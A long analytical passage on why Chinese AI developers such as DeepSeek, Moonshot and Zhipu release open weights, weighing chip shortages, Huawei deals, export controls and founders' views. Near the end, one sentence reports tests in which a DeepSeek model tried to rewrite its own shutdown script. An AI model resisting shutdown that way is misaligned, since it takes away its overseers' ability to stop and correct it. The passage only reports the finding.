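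Analysts Shan and Patel argue that Huawei gives DeepSeek hardware it can't get elsewhere in exchange for the models and engineering that make the hardware useful. They call the September software release a product of this exchange. The transcript gives the size of DeepSeek's allotment, but no known document links it to DeepSeek's help. ByteDance was among the main buyers even though it keeps its best models closed, so a company doesn't have to publish weights to get Ascends. If Huawei fills an order for 160,000 chips while other customers are waiting, that will be better evidence of special treatment.

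China's state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). The round raised slightly more than 50 billion yuan. Liang personally put in 20 billion, and Tencent, the battery maker CATL, NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital together put in 24 billion, so the fund can't have contributed much more than a tenth. Liang told the investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek "a cent" if it failed. Any connection between the fund's investment and Huawei is a guess. The fund may have wanted DeepSeek to support Chinese chips, or it may simply have wanted a share of China's best-known AI company.

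DeepSeek may also hope for cheaper chips, since it has tied V4-Pro's price to Huawei's output. It hasn't said this is why it helps Huawei, but the inference is reasonable. A developer with two possible suppliers can bargain with both, and a developer that plans to train on Ascends in 2027 needs the software to work by then. The benefit is some way off, because Liang expected the shortage of Chinese chips to last through 2028.

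### Supporting Ascend without publishing weights

These motives explain why a developer would adapt its model to Ascend, but they explain much less well why it would publish the weights. DeepSeek could keep a model closed, run it on Huawei's chips and save the same amount. If Huawei needed the weights, DeepSeek could share them privately, and the release-day support suggests that it already does something similar.

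DeepSeek was already publishing weights in 2024, when it trained on Nvidia's H800 and had no known arrangement with Huawei. It began helping Ascend later, so that can't be why it first published weights, though it may be one reason to continue.

Publishing V4's weights creates a larger market for Chinese chips than private licensing would have. If DeepSeek had licensed V4 privately to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, they would probably still have placed their large orders for Ascends. But it would have been much harder for DeepSeek to sign contracts with every bank and local government that wanted to run the model, or to work with eight chipmakers at once. Smaller chipmakers such as Iluvatar CoreX gain the most from publication because a developer has little reason to negotiate with them, though they have little to offer DeepSeek in return.

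Demand for chips better explains why companies publish open models if they make chips as well as models. Baidu published its Qianfan-VL models and documented that it had trained them on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. Such a release also advertises the chips, and customers can test the models themselves. Alibaba owns the chip designer T-Head, and Huawei, which sells Ascend chips, has an obvious commercial reason to publish its Pangu models. Moonshot has no chips to sell, so this motive does little to explain why it publishes Kimi.

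Developers have trained several other open models wholly or partly on Chinese chips. Hugging Face lists Zhipu's GLM-Image and state-owned China Telecom's TeleChat3 as trained entirely on them. Ant Group, a financial technology company, trained its Ling models partly on Chinese chips and reported that this cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by about 20%. Ant would have saved that money even if it had kept the models closed.

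The Chinese government wants to be independent of Nvidia, which gives officials a reason to encourage open releases. Whether this changes a developer's decision depends on what officials offer or threaten, and there is little evidence of such offers or threats.

### More demand for chips that Huawei can't make

Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so a popular open model may just make chips more expensive for the company that published it. The journalist Amanda Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by late August. In October Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that production fell far short of demand in China and urged suppliers to work faster.

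Prices have risen accordingly. Huxiu reports that the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, and that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months. At 20,000 yuan per chip, the 950PR increase would add 320 million yuan to the cost of 16,000 chips. That is more than twice what DeepSeek would save from software that runs 10% faster.

V4 probably caused only part of the price increase. Huxiu attributes the increase mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, and Cambricon adjusted its prices too. Chinese companies had few alternatives to Ascends, so they would have competed for them even without V4. Another popular model also raises the price much less when buyers are already waiting for every chip.

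Better software also lets a limited number of chips do more work, as the Shenzhen team showed with the 910C. A chip shortage makes such improvements more valuable, but it also means they can't much increase the number of chips Huawei sells for now. If Huawei can make 100 chips and customers want 150, a model that raises demand to 200 will raise prices, but Huawei will still sell only 100 chips.

Building a market for Ascend chips would therefore help mostly in later years. Customers who learn to use CANN now may stay with Huawei when it can make more chips, and higher prices give its suppliers more money to expand. Neither does much for a developer that needs cheaper chips this year. The strategy makes more sense for DeepSeek, which is planning several years ahead and may soon train on Ascends.

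### Open weights sell Nvidia chips too

Published weights don't favour Chinese hardware. Nvidia offered DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its website the day the model appeared on Hugging Face (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia also publishes its own open models, called Nemotron. It has the same reason as Huawei to support open models, because every company that runs one needs chips. Publishing V4 for everyone would therefore be an odd way for DeepSeek to take business from Nvidia.

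How much open models increase demand for Chinese chips depends on where the customers are. In China, neither the US nor the Chinese government lets companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely, so much of the demand for running open models goes to Huawei and its domestic competitors. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July. In August, Nvidia warned investors that its difficulties in China were helping competitors gain customers and programmers. Xu believes Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, though Huawei has published no figures.

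Xu said that Huawei has no plans for a broad expansion overseas while it can't meet demand in China. An American company that hosts DeepSeek or Kimi will usually buy or rent Nvidia chips, so the same model can increase sales of Ascend chips in China and Nvidia chips in the United States.

Import restrictions, more than open weights, direct Chinese customers to Huawei. If companies in China could buy chips freely, a new open model might well help Nvidia more, because new models usually run first and best on its software. That was true even of V4. DeepSeek published its CUDA code for exchanging data between experts alongside the model in April, but did not release its Ascend tools until the end of September. A developer publishing mainly to build a market for Huawei would probably have released the Ascend tools first.

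## Whether developers with less compute release more

If a shortage of chips leads developers to publish their weights, the developers with the fewest chips should publish most readily. ByteDance and DeepSeek fit this prediction. ByteDance has far more compute than any Chinese start-up and keeps its best Doubao models closed, while DeepSeek has much less and publishes its best. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is the opposite. They cite Alibaba, and say that small companies short of chips have often kept their models closed in order to charge for access, and began publishing weights only when they had to.

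Few Chinese developers disclose how many chips they own, so the table gives rough indications for nine of them. "With conditions" means some commercial users need a separate agreement or approval.

| Developer | Signs of its computing power | Income from outside AI | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Very large, including a cluster in Malaysia | Advertising, video apps | Doubao closed |
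| Alibaba | Probably the largest in China | Online shopping, cloud | Qwen 3 Max closed, the later Qwen3.8-Max open with conditions |
| Tencent | Large, a main buyer of Ascend 950s | Games, advertising | Has published capable models |
| Baidu | Designs its own Kunlun chips | Search advertising | Ernie 4.5 open, Ernie 5.0 closed at launch |
| Meituan | Over 50,000 Chinese chips for one model | Food delivery | LongCat-Flash open |
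| DeepSeek | About 30,000 H100-equivalents | Founder's hedge fund | V4-Pro open |
| Moonshot | Ran short in July 2026 | None of note | Kimi K3.1 Pro open |
| Zhipu | Unknown, reportedly short | None of note | GLM-5.3 open with conditions |
| MiniMax | Unknown | None of note | M3 open with conditions |

DeepSeek's figure adds its allotment of 16,000 Huawei chips, converted to H100-equivalents, to the 20,000 Nvidia-class chips that Liang mentioned in May. Moonshot's total is unknown. In a post that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported in October that anyone could download Zhipu's newest model.

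### What nine companies can show

All four start-ups publish their best models, and the companies that have recently held back a flagship are all large. This fits the claim that developers with less compute release more, but it could easily be chance. Suppose ByteDance and Baidu count as closed and the other seven companies as open. Nine companies make 36 possible pairs, and 10 of those consist of two large companies, so if chance alone decided which two stayed closed, both would be large 28% of the time. If Alibaba also counts as closed, as it was when it withheld Qwen 3 Max, the probability that all the closed companies are large falls to 12%. The pattern would be striking only if all five large companies were closed and all four start-ups open, which would happen by chance once in 126 times.

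These odds also assume that the companies decide independently, but DeepSeek's success with R1 changed several rivals' minds within a few months. The nine companies therefore provide fewer than nine independent tests.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of chips from the effect of company size, because no start-up in the table is known to have anything close to Alibaba's supply of chips, and no large company is known to be as short of them as Moonshot was in July. Besides having more chips, the large companies have other income, popular apps to put a model into and, in some cases, a cloud business. A company with other income can afford either to give its model away or to keep it closed and wait for customers.

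The number of chips a company owns is also a poor measure of whether it can serve its users, because that depends on demand too. Suppose ByteDance could produce 100 units of output a day and its users wanted 120, while a start-up could produce 4 and its users wanted 4. ByteDance would have 25 times the start-up's capacity, but only the start-up could meet demand. The total number of chips matters more for the research argument, because a large experiment requires a certain number of chips however many users the company has.

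Kotasthane and colleagues deny that China is short of chips for serving models. They cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and blame poor planning for DeepSeek's freeze on new registrations in January 2025, when R1 became the most downloaded free app in the United States. They may be right about DeepSeek, but poor planning is a less convincing explanation for Moonshot's halt in July 2026, because the company had already had trouble with K2.5 in March. Moonshot could also be short of chips while cloud companies have idle ones. If anything, idle chips elsewhere make publishing weights more useful, because a developer short of chips can send its users to hosts with spare capacity.

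The comparison shows that scarcity alone doesn't decide who publishes, because Alibaba and Meituan publish large models without any sign of a severe shortage. Scarcity may still have some effect, but the comparison can't measure it.

### Alibaba's dispute over its best model

Kotasthane and colleagues call Alibaba China's most prolific publisher of open models, but most of those models are small. Alibaba loses almost no API income by giving away a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that runs on a laptop. Its largest models are a better test of its openness, and it has released those less consistently. It kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access through its API.

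Cheung and Wang summarise Chinese media reports from January 2026 of a disagreement about this inside the company. The technical team wanted to publish the weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

Management took the position that the scarcity argument predicts for a company with plenty of chips. The technical team had the same chips but wanted the opposite, so the two groups seem to have disagreed about how to weigh income against influence.

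Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argues that releasing free models makes commercial sense for Alibaba because they increase demand for AI and therefore for computing power, which the company sells. He says developers that sell only models struggle to make money from open ones, whereas companies such as Alibaba and Google also own clouds and applications. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers who build on free Qwen models.

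On Tsai's account, having chips to rent out is a reason to publish. The usual argument is that a shortage of chips is the reason, but both can be true of different companies. Moonshot may publish because it has too few chips to serve its users, and Alibaba because it wants more users for the chips it has. If so, a comparison across companies could show no relation between chips and openness even though chips affect each company's decision. Alibaba's later licence for Qwen3.8-Max mainly restricts the large hosts that would compete with its cloud, which suits both sides of the company's dispute fairly well.

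### Companies that opened in 2025

US chip export controls were already in force in 2024, but Zhipu, Moonshot, Baidu and MiniMax all kept their flagship models closed that year. All four released the weights of a flagship model in 2025. If compute scarcity caused these releases, it is odd that the effect took more than two years to appear.

In a March 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, explained why the company kept its models closed. He said that closed developers attract more talent and capital and would end up with better models. He thought publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that companies that had fallen behind might publish theirs to stir things up, since those models had little value anyway. A year later, Moonshot had fallen behind DeepSeek, and in July 2025 it published Kimi K2, in effect doing what Yang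 had said such companies might do.

He explained more fully that August, saying the release was partly a matter of belief and partly market strategy. He said publishing does not help Moonshot improve its base model, but it can bring in downstream customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of K2. This is strong evidence against the research argument in Moonshot's case, because a founder hoping for free research from outsiders would have had good reason to mention it.

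Zhipu's account is similar. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, the Zhipu director who credited R1 with changing the leadership's mind, saying that a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". In other words, the company first gets more people to use the model, then earns money when some of them later pay for API access and other services.

Baidu's shift toward open models is the hardest to attribute to a chip shortage. Its founder, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall further behind closed ones. In February 2025, less than a month after R1 came out, Baidu announced that it would publish Ernie 4.5, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openly releasing the best models could help adoption. Before Baidu published the weights at the end of June, Li announced that the company had switched on a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips, so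 its computing power was growing as it became more open. Baidu then launched Ernie 5.0 as a closed model in November 2025.

MiniMax published its MiniMax-01 model a few days before DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have been reacting to R1's success. However, DeepSeek had already released V3 in December 2024.

Scarcity could have played a part in companies' decisions to release their models, even though it stayed the same while their policies changed. Suppose that before R1 a developer expected a release to bring 2 units of gain from fame and 2 from relieving its chip shortage, against a loss of 7 in exclusive revenue. It would keep its model closed. R1's success then leads the developer to expect more fame from a release, raising that gain to 4. Customers can also now use R1 as a good free alternative, which cuts the expected loss to 5. The developer now publishes because its total gain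 of 6 exceeds the loss. Its shortage has not changed, but without the shortage the gain would be only 4 and the developer would keep its model closed.

Compute also became somewhat scarcer in 2025. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January, a few days before R1 appeared, and restricted the H20 in April. Zhipu and Moonshot published their flagships in July, after three months in which H20s were hard to get. Reasoning models and coding agents were also using many more tokens per task, so the same chips served fewer customers. Because R1's example and the tighter chip supply came at about the same time for Zhipu and Moonshot, the companies' own statements are the only evidence that points to R1 rather than scarcity. Baidu's decision is easier to attribute to R1 because it came before the H20 restrictions.

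### Developers outside China

Companies that face no export controls on chips also publish weights, so a developer doesn't need a chip shortage to do so. Kotasthane and colleagues point to Meta, which owned one of the largest clusters in the world when it released its Llama models. They add that Google and Nvidia also publish models, though weaker ones than the best Chinese releases. Amazon does too. These companies earn most of their money from advertising, chips, shopping or cloud services, much like Alibaba, so a free model doesn't threaten their main business.

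The French company Mistral is closer in size to the Chinese start-ups. In early 2024 it offered its Large model only as a paid service, and in December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence. A company outside the controls therefore made the same change as Zhipu and Moonshot over roughly the same period. Mistral has much less money and computing power than OpenAI, so a shortage may still have influenced it. But American export policy didn't cause that shortage, and Mistral had other possible reasons for the change, since it was behind the leaders and competing with free Chinese models.

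R1 seems to have affected even OpenAI, which released two open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its best ones closed. They were the company's first open language models in more than five years.

Some developers run short of chips and stay closed. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of GPUs and would have to release GPT-4.5 in stages. OpenAI limited access, charged a high price and brought more chips into use, rather than publishing the weights for others to serve. A closed developer with loyal customers can profit from excess demand in this way, as the earlier example with flexible prices showed. Moonshot had fewer options because it couldn't buy tens of thousands of chips at short notice, and a big price rise might have sent its customers to DeepSeek.

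The controls could therefore matter more because they stop a developer from buying chips to end a queue than because they create queues. An effect on releases would then be most likely among developers that face both a long-lasting shortage and strong open rivals, as Moonshot does. In early 2025, OpenAI had no long-lasting shortage and no strong open rivals, or at least its customers did not yet treat R1 as a substitute for GPT-4.5.

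### What the rival explanations predict

Yang's 2024 remarks imply that if developers publish their models because they are behind and need attention, they should stop once they catch up. Yet Moonshot published Kimi K3 even though it beat every rival on a front-end coding leaderboard based on blind tests by software developers. However, Moonshot did move in the predicted direction by tightening the licence, and K3 still trailed the best American models overall.

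Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that start-ups learned from R1 how a release can help them find investors and staff. He also cites the chip shortage as a reason to release models.

The need for attention and the shortage of chips are hard to separate. According to 李 and 温, Liang told the investors in May that computing resources could explain every difference between Chinese and American developers, even in talent. That is surely an exaggeration, but if Moonshot is behind OpenAI largely because it has fewer chips, and publishes its models because it is behind, then the controls help to cause the releases after all. The effect would be slow, because more chips would not change Moonshot's policy until it had used them to train a model good enough to sell without the publicity.

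If companies release models because foreign customers distrust Chinese services, rather than because they lack compute, those that want to sell abroad should publish, and those that earn their money in China should have less reason to. ByteDance's policy for Doubao, which serves mainly Chinese users, is consistent with this, and Li Zixuan gave distrust as one of Zhipu's motives. Baidu does not fit, since it also earns most of its money in China but published Ernie 4.5. More chips in Beijing would do little to persuade an American bank that refuses to send its data there. But if the bank runs the model through an American host, the developer also needs fewer chips of its own. A company may therefore release a model both to reach distrustful customers and to save compute, but mention only the more flattering reason.

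Price competition should make openness spread from one company to the next. By early 2026, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, companies had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator. When so many developers sell similar products, prices fall towards cost, and a company loses little by giving its weights away. Price competition explains well why so many companies opened their models within months of R1. It also implies that companies will become less open as weaker competitors drop out. Liang expects about two large companies and two small ones to be enough for the Chinese market. In 2026 Zhipu and DeepSeek raised their prices and several developers put conditions on their largest models, but they kept publishing the weights, perhaps because competition had not yet eased enough.

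If a founder's convictions drive a developer's release policy, that policy should stay the same when prices, rivals and chip supplies change. DeepSeek comes closest to this pattern, having kept publishing throughout. In a 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one and said contributing to it earns respect.

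He repeated the point to investors in May and compared DeepSeek with Zhipu. In the version that 李 and 温 published, he said Zhipu's openness felt forced, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start. Li Zixuan's account of Zhipu's change of mind is much the same, which supports the claim about Zhipu even though a founder who is raising money will naturally describe his own company as principled and its rival as desperate. In both accounts the market forced the change, and neither man mentions chips.

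Liang's reasons for openness are partly commercial. He gave DeepSeek's vision as his first reason for publishing, then said that openness makes the business more likely to succeed. In his view, a company that tries to keep all the gains from something as large as AI will be left behind by history. This strategic belief doesn't depend on how many chips DeepSeek has.

State encouragement should affect companies similarly, however much compute they have. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing. Webster traces the wording to China's 2017 national AI plan, which came five years before the chip controls. Official support for openness in general therefore can't have begun as a response to the controls, although they may have strengthened it. Its effect on companies is doubtful, because developers seem free to ignore it. ByteDance has kept Doubao closed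 and Alibaba withheld Qwen 3 Max, without any publicly visible punishment.

The example of R1 explains Zhipu's and Baidu's change of policy better than a shortage of chips does. Liang's beliefs are the simplest explanation for DeepSeek's behaviour. Moonshot is the only company in the table for which attention, competition and scarcity all favour open release, and its record doesn't show which of them were necessary.

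### Beijing's proposed controls on open models

China's government could also change what companies publish for reasons unrelated to chips. Webster argues that it can already stop a release, so officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, since the state already watches and controls the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks officials are more likely to change their minds if a model helps attackers break into Chinese computer systems.

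A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a different reason why the government tolerates open-weight releases. The engineer said the best Chinese models are so large that most people lack the computing power to use them at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has that power, has stronger models of its own. This argument gets weaker as developers compress models and chips get cheaper.

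Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open models would only have to file them with a regulator. Advanced models would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws in computer systems. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were so close to the frontier.

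*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a draft that China's Ministry of Commerce published on 16 October, proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. They cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

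The strictest measures in China's draft export controls concern a few dangerous uses. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on China's most sensitive data.

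The controls would be much lighter for open releases. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside them. For new open releases of restricted technology, the ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that companies would get automatic licences, more or less on application. Developers would need no export licence to offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API or app, but they would need one to install it on servers abroad, with an easier procedure if they own the cloud. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while officials watch transfers of sensitive technology more closely.

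These rules could give a developer a new reason to publish its weights. Suppose Moonshot wanted Microsoft to run a closed Kimi model that contained restricted technology. Moonshot would need an ordinary export licence because the model would be on another company's servers abroad. If it published the weights first, it would get an automatic licence for the release, and the technology would then be public. On this reading of the draft, a company that wants foreign hosts has less paperwork if it publishes the weights. The rules came much too late to explain the releases of 2025 and most of 2026. But they will make it harder to tell whether a developer publishes later models because it is short of chips or because publishing is the easier way to export.

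Early signs suggest that officials are not holding up releases. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

DeepSeek has since set limits of its own in a policy published on 3 December, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights because they speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect its models. But it will now approve online service and open release separately, and rate each model for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

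| Level in an area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1: weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2: at least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Measures to reduce risk, tests without safety filters, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3: equal to or better than the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin, and the committee's approval |

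The tests without filters matter because people who download the weights don't get DeepSeek's online filters. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

The rating depends partly on what competitors publish. A DeepSeek model that would be L2 today drops to L1 if Moonshot first releases a more capable one, so each release by a rival makes the next one easier to approve. But if DeepSeek catches up with the leading American developers, which better access to chips would make more likely, its best model would be L3 and might have to stay on the company's servers. DeepSeek could then become more closed as its chip shortage eased, as the scarcity argument predicts, but because of the model's risk rather than the revenue lost by giving it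 away.

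## What easier access to chips would do to releases

If a chip shortage leads developers to publish their weights, more chips should lead some of them to stop. The opposite prediction is that more chips would give Chinese developers better models to publish. Washington reopened sales of Nvidia chips to China in 2025 and again in 2026, but very few chips arrived the first time and not many the second. Cases in which a developer's supply actually grew are therefore better evidence.

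### Why more chips might lead developers to close their models

Once a developer has enough chips to serve everyone willing to pay, it loses a sale whenever a customer goes to another host. If those sales are worth more than the fame and other benefits of publishing, the developer keeps its next model closed.

For this to happen, the chips have to reach a company that publishes its best model, such as Moonshot. More chips for ByteDance would change nothing, because its best models are already closed. The company also has to use the chips to serve its models, whereas DeepSeek seems to want its Nvidia chips mainly for research. Finally, the company's serving capacity has to grow faster than demand. If a developer can meet 4 out of 10 units of demand, and both its capacity and demand double, it can still meet only 40% of demand.

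How much a developer loses when a customer leaves also depends on whether it rents or buys its chips. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, notes that even a free model costs money to run, and that this cost rises with revenue. In his example, a company spends 50 cents on computing for each dollar of sales. If it rents chips by the hour, it saves those 50 cents when a customer leaves and loses only 50 cents of profit. If it has already bought the chips, it saves little and loses nearly the whole dollar. Letting developers buy chips should therefore push them towards closed models more strongly than letting them rent chips would.

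Easier access would also help the hosts. If Alibaba's cloud could buy as many chips as it wanted, it could offer Kimi to more of Moonshot's customers, perhaps at a lower price. Moonshot would then lose more business by publishing Kimi's weights than if it alone had received new chips.

### Why developers might publish better models instead

The opposite prediction is that easier access to chips would lead to more open releases. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can concentrate enough chips on one important project to train a competitive model, but that its limited total supply restricts how many companies can work at the frontier and how many models they can train at once. More chips should therefore allow more strong models. Developers would publish these too, because they would still want fame and foreign customers who distrust Chinese services, and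 Liang would still believe in openness.

This argument has a weak step, because a better model is also worth more if the developer keeps it closed. Suppose that publishing a model brings 5 units of benefit and costs 4 in lost revenue, so the developer publishes. A much stronger model might bring 6 units of benefit but cost 8, and the developer would keep it closed even if it still couldn't serve every customer. Foreign distrust would remain a reason to publish however good the model was, but the need for attention, which mattered to Moonshot, would probably fade.

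Official encouragement might fade too. Webster notes that when Xi called for more open source in a July 2026 speech, he also asked for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Officials who tolerate the release of today's models may object to releasing much stronger ones.

Both predictions could come true at once. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* observes that many Chinese companies publish slightly older models and keep their most advanced ones closed. A developer with more chips could publish more models than before and still withhold its best. The number of releases is therefore a poor test. Whether a developer publishes its flagship is more informative, because it could sell that model for the most.

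### The return of the H20 in 2025

Chinese companies had fairly easy access to chips for serving models in 2024. MERICS reports that Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20s in China that year, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. Zhipu, Moonshot, Baidu and MiniMax still kept their flagship models closed that year.

One would expect this if plentiful chips encouraged developers to stay closed, but MiniMax and Baidu changed their policies before the United States restricted the H20, and DeepSeek published its models throughout. The sales total also doesn't show how many H20s went to start-ups rather than to the big internet companies.

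That August, the US government relented and said Nvidia could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if it handed over 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had earned nothing from H20 sales to China in the quarter just ended, but thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next one if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20 chips. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, said that large orders had "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Even at only $10,000 each, that would be 5,000 chips, compared with more than a million in 2024. Some may have gone to other countries, since Nvidia had sold part of its H20 stock outside China in the previous quarter. According to Hugging Face, Chinese regulators had reportedly told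 companies to cancel their Nvidia orders.

DeepSeek and Zhipu kept publishing their models that autumn, and Baidu went back to a closed flagship. The extra chips hadn't arrived by then, so these decisions don't show how developers respond to having more.

### How many H200s arrived in 2026

President Trump cleared the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. Seven months later, on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

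Deliveries then increased. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were worth less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to 26 July. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, AsiaOne reported when the shipments stopped.

| Date | What happened | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump clears H200 sales | None |
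| 15 January 2026 | US begins case-by-case review | None |
| By May | US approves 10 Chinese buyers | Few or none |
| Quarter to 26 July | First licensed shipments | Under $0.9 billion |
| Quarter to 25 October | Larger licensed shipments | $2.4 billion |
| Early November | Stockpile waits in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping | No more planned |

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile figure to two unnamed people. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The two quarters of sales total at most $3.3 billion. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is at most $5,500 each, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales, or the figure is too high.

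These chips add little to China's capacity while they are held in Hong Kong. James reports that each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

Several big internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means five, that is 50,000 chips, or less than 2% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are estimated to own or rent. Ten thousand would have greatly helped a start-up such as DeepSeek, which had only about 20,000 comparable chips in May, but the known recipients are ByteDance and Tencent.

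Prices also suggest that the shortage continued. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If licensed imports had made chips plentiful, that price should have fallen.

Beijing also limited what companies could do with the chips. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for serving. A developer could still move its training to H200s and use its older Nvidia chips to serve users. But the policy would mostly improve models rather than shorten waits for users, so it is a poor test of whether developers stop releasing weights once they can serve everyone.

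DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all published strong models between August and November, but the H200s probably contributed little. None of the three companies is known to have received many of the chips, and a flagship model takes months to develop. Chinese companies were also releasing strong models quickly before the deliveries began. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) counted three released in the two months to late July that were nearly as powerful as America's frontier systems.

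### Developers whose supply really grew

DeepSeek is the clearest case of an open-weight developer that got many more chips. If the leaked transcript is right, most of its Nvidia chips arrived in the spring of 2026, at least doubling the number it had. In August it still released the new V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence.

This slightly favours the prediction that developers with more chips keep publishing. DeepSeek has the founder most committed to openness, so it would probably be the last developer to stop. Its peak-hour prices also suggest that demand was still straining its capacity in August.

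Baidu's record can support either prediction. It published the weights of Ernie 4.5 when it already had a new cluster of Kunlun chips, but kept Ernie 5.0 closed five months later. The cluster may have made Baidu more confident that it could serve its own users, though its founder had preferred closed models long before it was built.

Chips rented abroad, which Zakaria estimates at about 1 million H100-equivalents, have added far more capacity than either reopening of Nvidia's sales. But much of it serves ByteDance, which kept its best models closed throughout. The estimate is also a single total, so it can't show whether any developer changed its release policy as it rented more chips.

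Moonshot might be a better example, if it used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, as a White House official alleged. Its licence did become stricter between K2 and K3, which is a small step towards closed releases. But K3 was also a much more valuable model. Its launch overwhelmed Moonshot's capacity, so spare chips can't be why the company tightened the licence.

### Nvidia cards for serving users in 2027

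A weaker Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 5500, may provide a better test than the H200. It is a graphics card for professional computers that complies with the export rules. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, and that Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million in total.

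Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that buyers plan to use the cards mainly for serving models. In 2025, Chinese companies avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it was too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued that card, and its price in China has doubled. Companies now seem much more willing to pay for extra capacity than they were a year ago.

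Nvidia can't supply most of these orders. One source told Reuters that partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards if it applied to all 6 million. Samples are due in December 2026 and commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) forecasts deliveries of about 1% of the orders, or 60,000 cards, in the first four months.

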